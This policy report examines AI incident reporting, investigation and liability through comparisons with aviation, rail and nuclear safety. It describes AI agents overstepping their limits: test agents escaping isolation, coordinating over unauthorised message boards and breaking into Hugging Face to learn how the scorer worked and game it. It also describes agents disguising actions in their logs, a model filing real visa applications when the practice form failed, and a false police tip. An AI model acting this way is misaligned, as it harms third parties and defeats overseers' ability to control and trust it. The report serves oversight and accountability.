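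The Cyber Safety Review Board appears to remain inactive. In November 2026 legislators were proposing a new cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The old board had depended on an executive order and on money and staff from the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed its members. A president can remove members of the NTSB too, but only Congress can abolish the agency. Nobody measured whether the old board's three reports reduced later breaches.

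### Nuclear power

The nuclear industry had a warning similar to the one at Dulles. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that this could happen again, but the warning did not reach other plants. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake after a similar valve stuck, and part of the reactor core melted.

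Later that year American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It analyses events at reactors and sends the lessons to every operator. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit and grade each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the companies' chief executives, who can see how their companies compare. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

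Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute, described its members as hostages of each other. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. American law also makes every reactor owner help pay for an accident if the damage exceeds the plant owner's insurance.

Peer pressure worked slowly at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticised the plant for years, but the company did not correct the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the company harder, and the company's top executives left. The episode suggests that the institute's private criticism had more effect once the regulator had acted.

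Emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from several per reactor each year around 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably helped, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies improved equipment and training. Every company that ran a reactor joined the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

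No American power reactor has had a core melt since 1979, over roughly 4,500 reactor-years. By the calculation in the previous section, that record does not rule out a rate as high as one melt per 1,500 reactor-years. The industry has also had at least one alarming near miss. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither the institute nor the regulator had caught the damage earlier.

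### Which features made the difference

Legal protection seems useful but insufficient. All four railway sites promised it, yet Site 4 had no measurable safety benefit. Workers there had reason to doubt the promise after the company disciplined a colleague. England's healthcare investigator has stronger protection in law than most bodies outside aviation, but nobody yet knows whether this has made patients safer.

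Macrae's emphasis on investigation fits Site 4, which had plenty of reports but too little detail to find causes. It fits Site 2 less well, because a crew's report of a broken switch prevented a derailment there without any analysis. Investigation matters most when people don't know what is wrong or how to fix it. The cyber board could investigate, but it relied on others to act on its reports, just as the controllers at Washington relied on others to act on their warnings.

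Shared risk plausibly explains why the nuclear industry was willing to accept peer review, but the people who approve and pay for safety changes probably need to fear the accident themselves. Train crews share the danger of a derailment, and that did not persuade the big freight railways to join. A nuclear executive whose plant might close because of another company's mistake has a stronger reason to pay than a railway executive whose competitor has a derailment.

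Feedback had less visible influence than one might expect. Railway workers said they wrote more detailed reports when they heard what earlier ones had led to. Yet communication was only fair or poor at most of the sites, including at least two of the three where derailments fell. All three of those sites had a senior manager who championed the programme and a union that helped carry out the changes.

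This is still thin evidence. Even if programme quality had no effect on safety, there would be a one in four chance that the worst-run site would be the only one that didn't improve. The evaluators' rating of each programme also included whether people there thought it was valuable, which is partly a judgement about results.

The comparison between industries is even weaker evidence. Four features that can each be present or absent give 16 possible combinations, and four industries can cover at most four of them. The industries also measured different things, and some measured nothing. A single large railway could provide better evidence by introducing the system at its terminals in random order and comparing derailments at terminals that already have it with derailments at terminals still waiting for it.

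## Duties, near misses and legal protection in AI incident reporting

Reporting to the ASRS is voluntary, and most reports describe events that hurt nobody. The first laws on AI incidents require companies to report, but in most cases only after something has caused serious harm.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It followed a study that the state's governor had requested, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which favoured a system for reporting harm from AI already in use because no safety policy can prevent every bad outcome. Under SB 53, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

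- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
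- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois's SB 315 addresses the same subject.

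The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not include near misses. Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These deadlines apply once the act's rules for high-risk systems do. For general-purpose models, the EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the act.

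| Rules | Who reports | Deadline after learning of the incident | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office |
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
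| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | As above, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office |

California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised summaries. EU authorities must protect trade secrets and source code. These rules limit who can read a report, but they do not shield the company from a penalty for what the report describes. A pilot who files with NASA gets both confidentiality and protection from penalties.

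The thresholds also leave out many incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and California officials said state law did not require a report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI.

### Control incidents and near misses

Federal guidance published in October 2026 covers much more, but it is voluntary. NIST, which develops technical standards, wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The guidance sets out ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The practices begin with limiting what an agent can reach and end with telling the people affected, the government and the public when something goes wrong.

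The guidance uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company. If an agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page, it is following instructions, so that action alone would not make the event a control incident.

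A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Suppose a company tells an agent to work only inside a test network, and the agent tries to reach the internet. This is a control incident if the agent gets out, but probably a near miss if a firewall stops it.

Aviation separates near misses from incidents differently. By its definition, an agent that escaped but did no damage would be a near miss. Under the federal guidance, the escape is already an incident, and a near miss is an event one step before it. Anyone comparing counts from the two industries would have to allow for this difference.

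Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a suitable test case in October 2026. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in all, in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised.

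This looks like a control incident under the federal definition. Anthropic reported it to the government even though it does not appear to meet any of California's four tests, since nobody was hurt and the model was not deceiving its developer.

### Eight weeks or more before anyone noticed

Another of Anthropic's disclosures involved slow detection, which a shorter reporting deadline would not solve. In July a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it.

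Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Detection took between eight and twelve weeks, and notification took about two weeks at most. Under the laws in the table, the reporting period begins when the company learns of an incident, so a company could have told the police on the same date and still met a 15-day deadline.

The ASRS waiver handles this better, because its 10-day limit can run from the date when the pilot should have noticed the violation. A similar clause for AI would give companies a reason to read their own logs, because the deadline could pass even if they hadn't looked. It would be hard to decide how soon a competent company should have noticed an incident, since that depends on how many logs it has and how good its monitoring tools are.

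Pilots rarely take months to notice a mistake, and the United crew at Dulles noticed theirs after landing. When an agent goes wrong in one of thousands of automated test runs, there may be no human witness. A reader named Justin Philip Flores, commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot's essay on AI incident reporting, wrote that Anthropic had not been checking its logs until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. He also described an escape by ROME, an agent belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's engineers first thought the escape was an ordinary security incident, and traced it to their own agent only when they compared firewall records with training records.

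Flores also contrasted AI with aviation, where controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not its pilot reports anything. Outsiders cannot see into an AI company's test environment this way. Reuters reported in The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) that companies often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

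The airlines' automated checks of flight data are therefore the better comparison. But automated monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services that run generative AI, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

### What the White House has asked for

Soon after Anthropic's disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it cannot fine a company that does not disclose an incident, although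 some of its members run agencies that can.

At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. A month later he reported progress on national standards but did not present a finished set. In November NIST also published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a workshop it had held in May with more than 400 participants. It lists sharing incident information and defining who is responsible for what among the areas for future work. Meanwhile, companies can report voluntarily to NIST, the NSA and CISA through the channels described in the October guidance.

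The administration has also changed its position on punishment, or at least its emphasis. In October it presented legal liability as the way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). In November task force officials urged agencies to be more lenient with companies that come forward, arguing that existing enforcement standards might be outdated and discourage people from sharing information.

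Accounts differ on who would benefit. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, described the relief as an incentive for AI companies to report their own incidents, and called it a reversal. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described it as relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. Under that version, agencies would give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). The difference matters because a bank hacked by an agent is a victim, while the company that built the agent may be at fault.

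In December the US administration was preparing a presidential memorandum to reduce liability for people and companies that voluntarily report security flaws or incidents, according to *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The memorandum would tell agencies to review their policies to that end, including for incidents that people and companies have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies would have 12 months to act, and companies would remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. The plan builds on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire on 11 December.

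A safe harbour for cybersecurity would not necessarily cover an AI company's control incidents. As the October guidance points out, a control incident comes from an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data. The break-in at Hugging Face was both, but a false tip to the police from an AI system involves no hacking, so a company that reported one might get no protection.

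### Seven choices in designing a system

Setting up a reporting system requires several decisions that are easy to confuse with one another. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) identified seven and examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to see the consequences of each decision. The table applies the seven decisions to the ASRS and SB 53.

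| Dimension | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Finding hazards | Alerting the state to grave failures |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, to NASA | Developers and members of the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Almost any safety problem | Four kinds of critical safety incident |
| Whether harm has occurred | Usually not | Usually yes |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, with a waiver as the incentive | Compulsory for developers, with fines |
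| Anonymity | NASA removes names | The state knows which developer reported |
| What happens next | Alerts, a database and a newsletter | Anonymised summaries |

The two systems differ in nearly every row, but an industry could reasonably have both, as aviation does. Operators must report accidents, and pilots may report everything else. A compulsory system needs a narrow definition because a company has to know when it is breaking the law, but a voluntary system can use a vague one because the worst outcome is an unnecessary report.

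GovAI's brief instead recommends widening compulsory reporting to include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Anthropic's visa applications came from a test, so a law covering only products on sale would not have applied to them. To encourage companies to report early and candidly, the brief also recommends trying out safe harbours, which are legal promises that regulators or courts won't use certain disclosures against the company.

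The usual objection to compulsory reporting of near misses is that the recipients would get more reports than they could handle. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI companies already struggle with the number of alerts their monitors produce. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and its safeguards block a forbidden action in one in 10,000 of them. That developer would have 100 near misses a day, or about 3,000 a month. Five such developers would send 15,000 reports a month, while the ASRS usually receives about 10,000 a month from all of American aviation.

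People would learn little from most of those reports, as with the reports of routine falls that filled England's hospital database. A more workable rule would require monthly totals of ordinary blocked actions, and a full report only when the behaviour was new or when several safeguards failed before one worked. This requires an agreed severity scale. The October guidance has companies draw up their own scales and leaves a common one for later.

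### Who could play NASA's part

Pilots trusted NASA because it could not take away their licences. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposed NIST for the same role in AI, because it works closely with companies and does not regulate them. Congress would create a voluntary reporting hub there, at an estimated cost of $10-25 million a year. Reporters could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and only government agencies would see sensitive technical details. Satya Thallam, who co-wrote the proposal, still thought in November 2026 that Congress could plausibly set up a reporting system. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026), he blamed the recent escapes on faulty test environments that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented.

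NIST was a better candidate in 2024 than it is now. Its AI centre, which helped produce the October guidance, is supposed to be independent, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (Associated Press, via PBS News, 2026). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court over unsafe products, sits on the White House task force, so a company might well suspect that a confidential report to NIST would reach him. This arrangement is close to the FAA's failed programme of 1975.

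The other two agencies behind the guidance also have drawbacks. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so a foreign company would be unlikely to confide in it. Croxton and colleagues doubted that CISA had the expertise to deal with harm outside cybersecurity.

Industry could run the system itself. In 2026 a group working under the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former United Nations official who wrote the CircleID essay, once reported himself to the ASRS after he misunderstood a controller and flew through the edge of restricted airspace. He liked the SAFE proposal but objected that it admits governments only as "non-controlling observers" and has no public body with a role like NASA's in the ASRS. He argued that if only the members learn the lessons, everyone else will keep making mistakes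 that the members already understand.

The American nuclear industry's institute also keeps its findings among its members, and this arrangement seems to work fairly well. But every company that runs a reactor belongs to the institute, whereas anyone can download an open AI model. Accascina prefers to keep reports confidential and make the lessons public, with narrow exceptions and time limits. The company concerned could correct errors and point out dangers but would not have the final say on publication.

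This partly addresses the worry about trade secrets, because other companies usually need to know how a safeguard failed, not how the model was built. Hiding the company's name is harder. NASA can conceal one crew among thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and anyone in the industry will recognise the source of a strange enough incident. One freight railway left the close call programme because it feared being identified. Anonymity will often fail for the largest AI companies, so their protection would have to come mainly from limits on how others may use a report.

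### Who should file

Companies hold the logs, so any system needs reports from them. But a company's reports come through its managers and lawyers, who may prefer to leave alone a problem that an engineer knows about. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a presentation to NIST's workshop, Turri (2026) proposed a compulsory federal repository and a separate anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. Engineers risk losing their jobs, not a licence that a waiver could protect, so they need protection from their employers more than from the government. SB 53 gives some of this protection to staff who work on the gravest risks, and Croxton and colleagues wanted similar guarantees nationally.

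Outsiders will sometimes notice an incident before the company does. The October guidance asks companies to set up a way for third parties, such as a police department that has received an odd tip, to report incidents to them. Reports from outsiders matter even more for open models, since a developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argued that New York should collect reports from the whole chain of companies that adapt, host and use a model. They also argued against using the computing power spent on training to decide who must report. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that openly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices.

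An AI system could also file reports itself, about its own actions or another system's. Unlike a human witness, it is present at every run and can write thousands of reports cheaply. But Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. One of the events that SB 53 requires companies to report is a model deceiving its developer, which such a model would be least likely to mention. A report from an AI system is therefore a good reason to check the logs, but the lack of a report doesn't show that nothing went wrong.

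### What immunity would cover

The ASRS waiver protects one person from one agency's penalties, but an AI company faces several kinds of legal trouble at once. A candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for companies is a closer model. An airline that discovers its own inadvertent violation can normally avoid a civil penalty if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation at once and makes a lasting correction. Under the same conditions, an AI company would get no protection if it came forward only after an outside researcher had caught its agent misbehaving, or if it reported the same fault every few months without correcting it.

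Such a waiver binds only the agency that grants it. A presidential memorandum can tell federal agencies to hold back, but it cannot by itself stop lawsuits by state attorneys general or by businesses that an AI agent has damaged. Blocking those lawsuits would take legislation, and there is a good argument against it, because victims would lose compensation in return for safety lessons that mostly benefit others. The American rule for the NTSB offers a compromise, since it keeps the agency's conclusions out of court but not its investigators' factual reports. Under a similar rule for AI, the Philadelphia police could obtain the logs of what the model did and sue over the police time it wasted. But they could not use the company's own analysis of why it happened, so engineers could write that analysis frankly.

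Regulators would still lose something under a safe harbour, as the FAA complained it did under the pilots' waiver. Flores thought legislators would find it hard to offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escapes. A regulator's loss depends on how many incidents it would have found on its own. If it would have discovered 10 incidents out of 100, and a safe harbour brings in reports of 60, it gives up at most 10 penalties and learns about at least 50 incidents it would have missed. With good monitoring from outside the companies, the safe harbour would benefit the public much less. That is a reason to give any safe harbour an end date, and to renew it only if companies have reported incidents that nobody else had found.

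## Evidence, independence and follow-up in AI incident investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards for it. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another, but they got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in was an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

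The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and told the public on 21 July. The agents had also got into systems belonging to users of other services, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

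OpenAI (2026) said it investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, under the oversight of its own Safety and Security Committee. It also let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, into the investigation. OpenAI and the researchers published separate reports on 26 August.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for ways to trick the program that scored the test and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scoring worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task.

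OpenAI was fairly frank in its report about missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to a security test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI shut down an internal service that agents had taken over. It added new restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents escaped again the next day. The leaders of incident response had not realised how significant the messages were.

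The researchers' remit did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion or the planned corrections. It also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI discusses its safeguards and corrections in its own report, so the public has mainly the company's account of the questions where the company had most at stake.

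### What evidence to keep

Air crash investigators need the airline's paperwork as well as the wreckage and the recorders. Sidhu and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI between technical records, such as logs of what an agent did, and organisational ones, such as records of who approved a change. The Hugging Face case shows what each kind can contribute.

| Record | What it helps to establish | In the Hugging Face case |
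|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which system acted, and whether it has changed since | An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest |
| Prompts, the instructions a model receives | Whether anybody asked for the behaviour | The agents had instructions to use only one specified method |
| Tool logs | What the agent did, step by step | Researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
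| Permissions | Whether the agent exceeded its access or had too much | Agents that should have been isolated shared an internal service |
| Human approvals | Who knew about a danger and let the work continue | Staff advised on 27 June that the test need not stop |

A flight recorder has a major advantage over these records because the aircraft cannot alter it, while agents may be able to alter theirs. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. These cases were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, the agents probably had enough access to edit or delete them, though METR thought it unlikely that they had changed much. A developer can reduce this risk by sending logs to a system the agents cannot reach and by copying everything as soon as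 it suspects an incident.

The records also have to be kept until somebody looks for them. OpenAI traced the agents' messages back to 12 May, about ten weeks before it detected the breach. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, investigators would have lost the earliest messages. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police at least eight weeks before the company noticed.

Storage costs are a poor reason to delete text logs. At four characters per token, a transcript of 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) would take up 20 megabytes, so a one-terabyte drive would hold 50,000 of them. Copies of the computers the agents were using would take up much more space. Privacy is a better reason for caution, because logs from public products contain people's conversations, and removing names does not always hide who those people are.

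The law leaves most of these choices to the developer. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require companies to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep. Under these laws, a developer could file its report on time and then let its logs expire. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that a report to the state needs little more than the date and a short summary.

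GovAI wants legislators to specify what developers must preserve. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress, would require developers to keep forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (automatic measurements of what a system is doing), according to Rep. Lieu's office. A minimum retention period would also help, provided it is longer than it usually takes to discover an incident.

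GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution, meaning ways to establish which agent did something and whose agent it was. An aircraft has a registration number on its fuselage for this purpose. An investigation can hardly begin if nobody knows which company has the logs. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

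### Why the cause is hard to establish

Investigators can read a log to see what an agent did, but if they run the model again from the same starting point, it may do something else. Language models normally choose each token partly at random. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions during a task, and on each one it has a 99.9 percent chance of repeating its original choice. The chance that it repeats all of them is:

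0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If an agent makes one different choice, everything that follows can change. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but to reproduce the incident they would also have to restore the websites, files and software versions the agent encountered. At Hugging Face they would have needed to run hundreds of other agents too, because the agents were responding to one another's messages.

A rerun that does not reproduce the behaviour therefore does not show that the log is wrong or that the problem has gone away. If a behaviour occurs in one run out of 10,000, investigators have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it in 1,000 reruns. By the calculation used earlier for aircraft, 1,000 clean runs are still compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 1,000.

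Investigators can learn more by running the model many times, changing one condition and comparing how often the behaviour occurs. For example, they could give 200 agents impossible tasks and another 200 solvable ones. If 40 agents in the first group cheat and only 4 in the second, the impossible tasks probably cause much of the cheating. Such an experiment explains a tendency rather than a single event, but developers need to correct the tendency.

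METR could not try this on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a model that has just escaped from a test, but it deprives investigators of something like the intact Eastwind aircraft, whose parts aviation investigators could remove and test for a rudder fault. One solution would be to let an investigator run the stored model under much stricter containment.

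Without experiments, the researchers could still trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them, and work out when each group had joined the attack. To check for missing data, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

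The impossible tasks are a plausible part of the explanation. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets cannot be attacked in the required way, and agents with such targets had a strong reason to look for a way to cheat. METR inferred this from what the agents did and wrote, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

The model's training may have been a deeper cause. OpenAI says the research model was trained during a period when agents already had an unauthorised message board and internet access. One researcher told METR that agents had learned to cooperate in some training tasks. Either could have made the model more likely to look for other agents and help them, but METR had no remit to investigate this.

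A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence for investigators. A model that receives the transcript afterwards can write a plausible explanation, as an outsider could, without reliable information about what produced the original choice. It may also have learned in training to give explanations that people find acceptable.

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works, is better evidence than an account it gives afterward, much as a cockpit recording is better than an interview months later. In this case the agents tried to disguise their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. Still, a model can leave out something that influenced it, and agents that expect investigators to read their reasoning might write it differently.

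AI analysis of the evidence has similar problems. The transcripts were so long that the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and its errors sometimes went unnoticed for a while. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed such lies.

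### Who should investigate

A developer knows its own systems and can start investigating at once. It also decides which embarrassing facts to look for and publish. OpenAI disclosed the warnings its staff had missed, which counts in its favour, but outsiders cannot know what a less candid company would have left out.

Inviting outside researchers helps with this, although the company still controls much of what they see. OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts. After the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a second set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first. The outside researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search the company's systems, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It allowed them to quote only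 thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. The outside researchers stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. Its more serious conflict of interest was that it needs companies to invite it back. The researchers acknowledged that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

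Under the NTSB's party system the government controls the evidence, whereas here the company under investigation did.

Illinois now requires an annual independent audit of the largest developers, according to LaRoche. A paid auditor could get to know a company better over several visits, but an auditor the company can replace has a reason to be lenient. An annual audit is also not designed to establish what happened during a particular incident.

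A regulator can compel evidence and order a correction, which makes it effective after a serious failure. Those powers may also lead engineers to tell it less, and it may have to judge rules it wrote or approvals it gave. OpenAI notified European authorities about the breach, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

Legislators can also demand answers. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate the company's role. House Democrats also signalled plans to investigate AI companies, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Public hearings can draw attention to an unanswered question, but executives who expect a political attack are unlikely to speculate openly about their mistakes.

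These weaknesses are the main argument for an independent board. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an agency that would find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend changes. GovAI has proposed requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that would closely resemble the NTSB. The president would nominate its five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers and forensic experts. It would not assign fault or legal liability, according to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*.

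The board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses in which somebody narrowly prevented such a hack. It is unclear whether the incident at Hugging Face, a private company that shares AI models, would qualify. The board would almost certainly not review the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because it involved no hacking.

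After a series of technology outages, a bipartisan bill in November proposed a cyber and AI review board. DiMolfetta reported that legislators were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies. The board was still a proposal in mid-November, and its usefulness would depend heavily on whether it had the powers, staff and legal basis that the old Cyber Safety Review Board lacked.

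Any such board would need computing power as well as staff. Three people studying one incident for six days needed about $400,000 worth of computing power. The board should also be able to analyse the evidence with another company's model, so that it doesn't depend on a model that took part in the incident. It would then have to protect the developer's secrets from that company, perhaps by running the model on the board's own computers.

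An independent board seems best for the most serious cases, with the developer's engineers supplying facts and outside researchers contributing expertise. For smaller incidents, an internal investigation with occasional outside checks is probably enough, because no board could examine thousands of them.

### Checking the correction and sharing the lesson

OpenAI's plan after the breach covers security and containment, monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended), and incident response. It includes automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents. These measures address weaknesses in the case, especially that the tests continued after warnings reached staff.

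But METR's investigation did not cover the plan, and a company that marks its own corrections as complete may close a case too early. In early July, for example, OpenAI corrected a faulty service, but the agents' persistent attempts to get around restrictions were also a problem, and they soon escaped again.

GovAI recommends requiring developers to produce a plan for correcting failures, and having someone check that they carry it out. An investigation board could set a deadline for each recommendation, but, like the NTSB, it would depend on a regulator to enforce the important ones.

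Checking a change to a model is harder than checking whether an airline has replaced a valve, because retraining could stop the behaviour in the original test but leave it in slightly different situations. An outside checker should therefore repeat the original test and try variations the developer has not seen. Developers can correct a model on their own servers for every customer, but they cannot recall copies other people have downloaded.

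Other companies need the lessons too. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes reports of similar misbehaviour by other developers' products, and one account put the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards.

A full explanation of a break-in may help somebody repeat it. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, stresses getting information to the people who can act on it. If details would let someone copy an attack, the forum post *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* suggests giving them only to people who need them to evaluate or fix the problem. It also suggests telling the public who is investigating and whether the company has paused access. Anyone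 who keeps information secret should identify the specific risk of releasing it and review the decision later.

OpenAI partly followed this approach when it privately told a software maker about a flaw on 6 July. The maker needed the technical details to repair its product, but competitors could learn much without those details, for example that impossible tasks can encourage cheating and that staff should stop a test if supposedly isolated agents start communicating.

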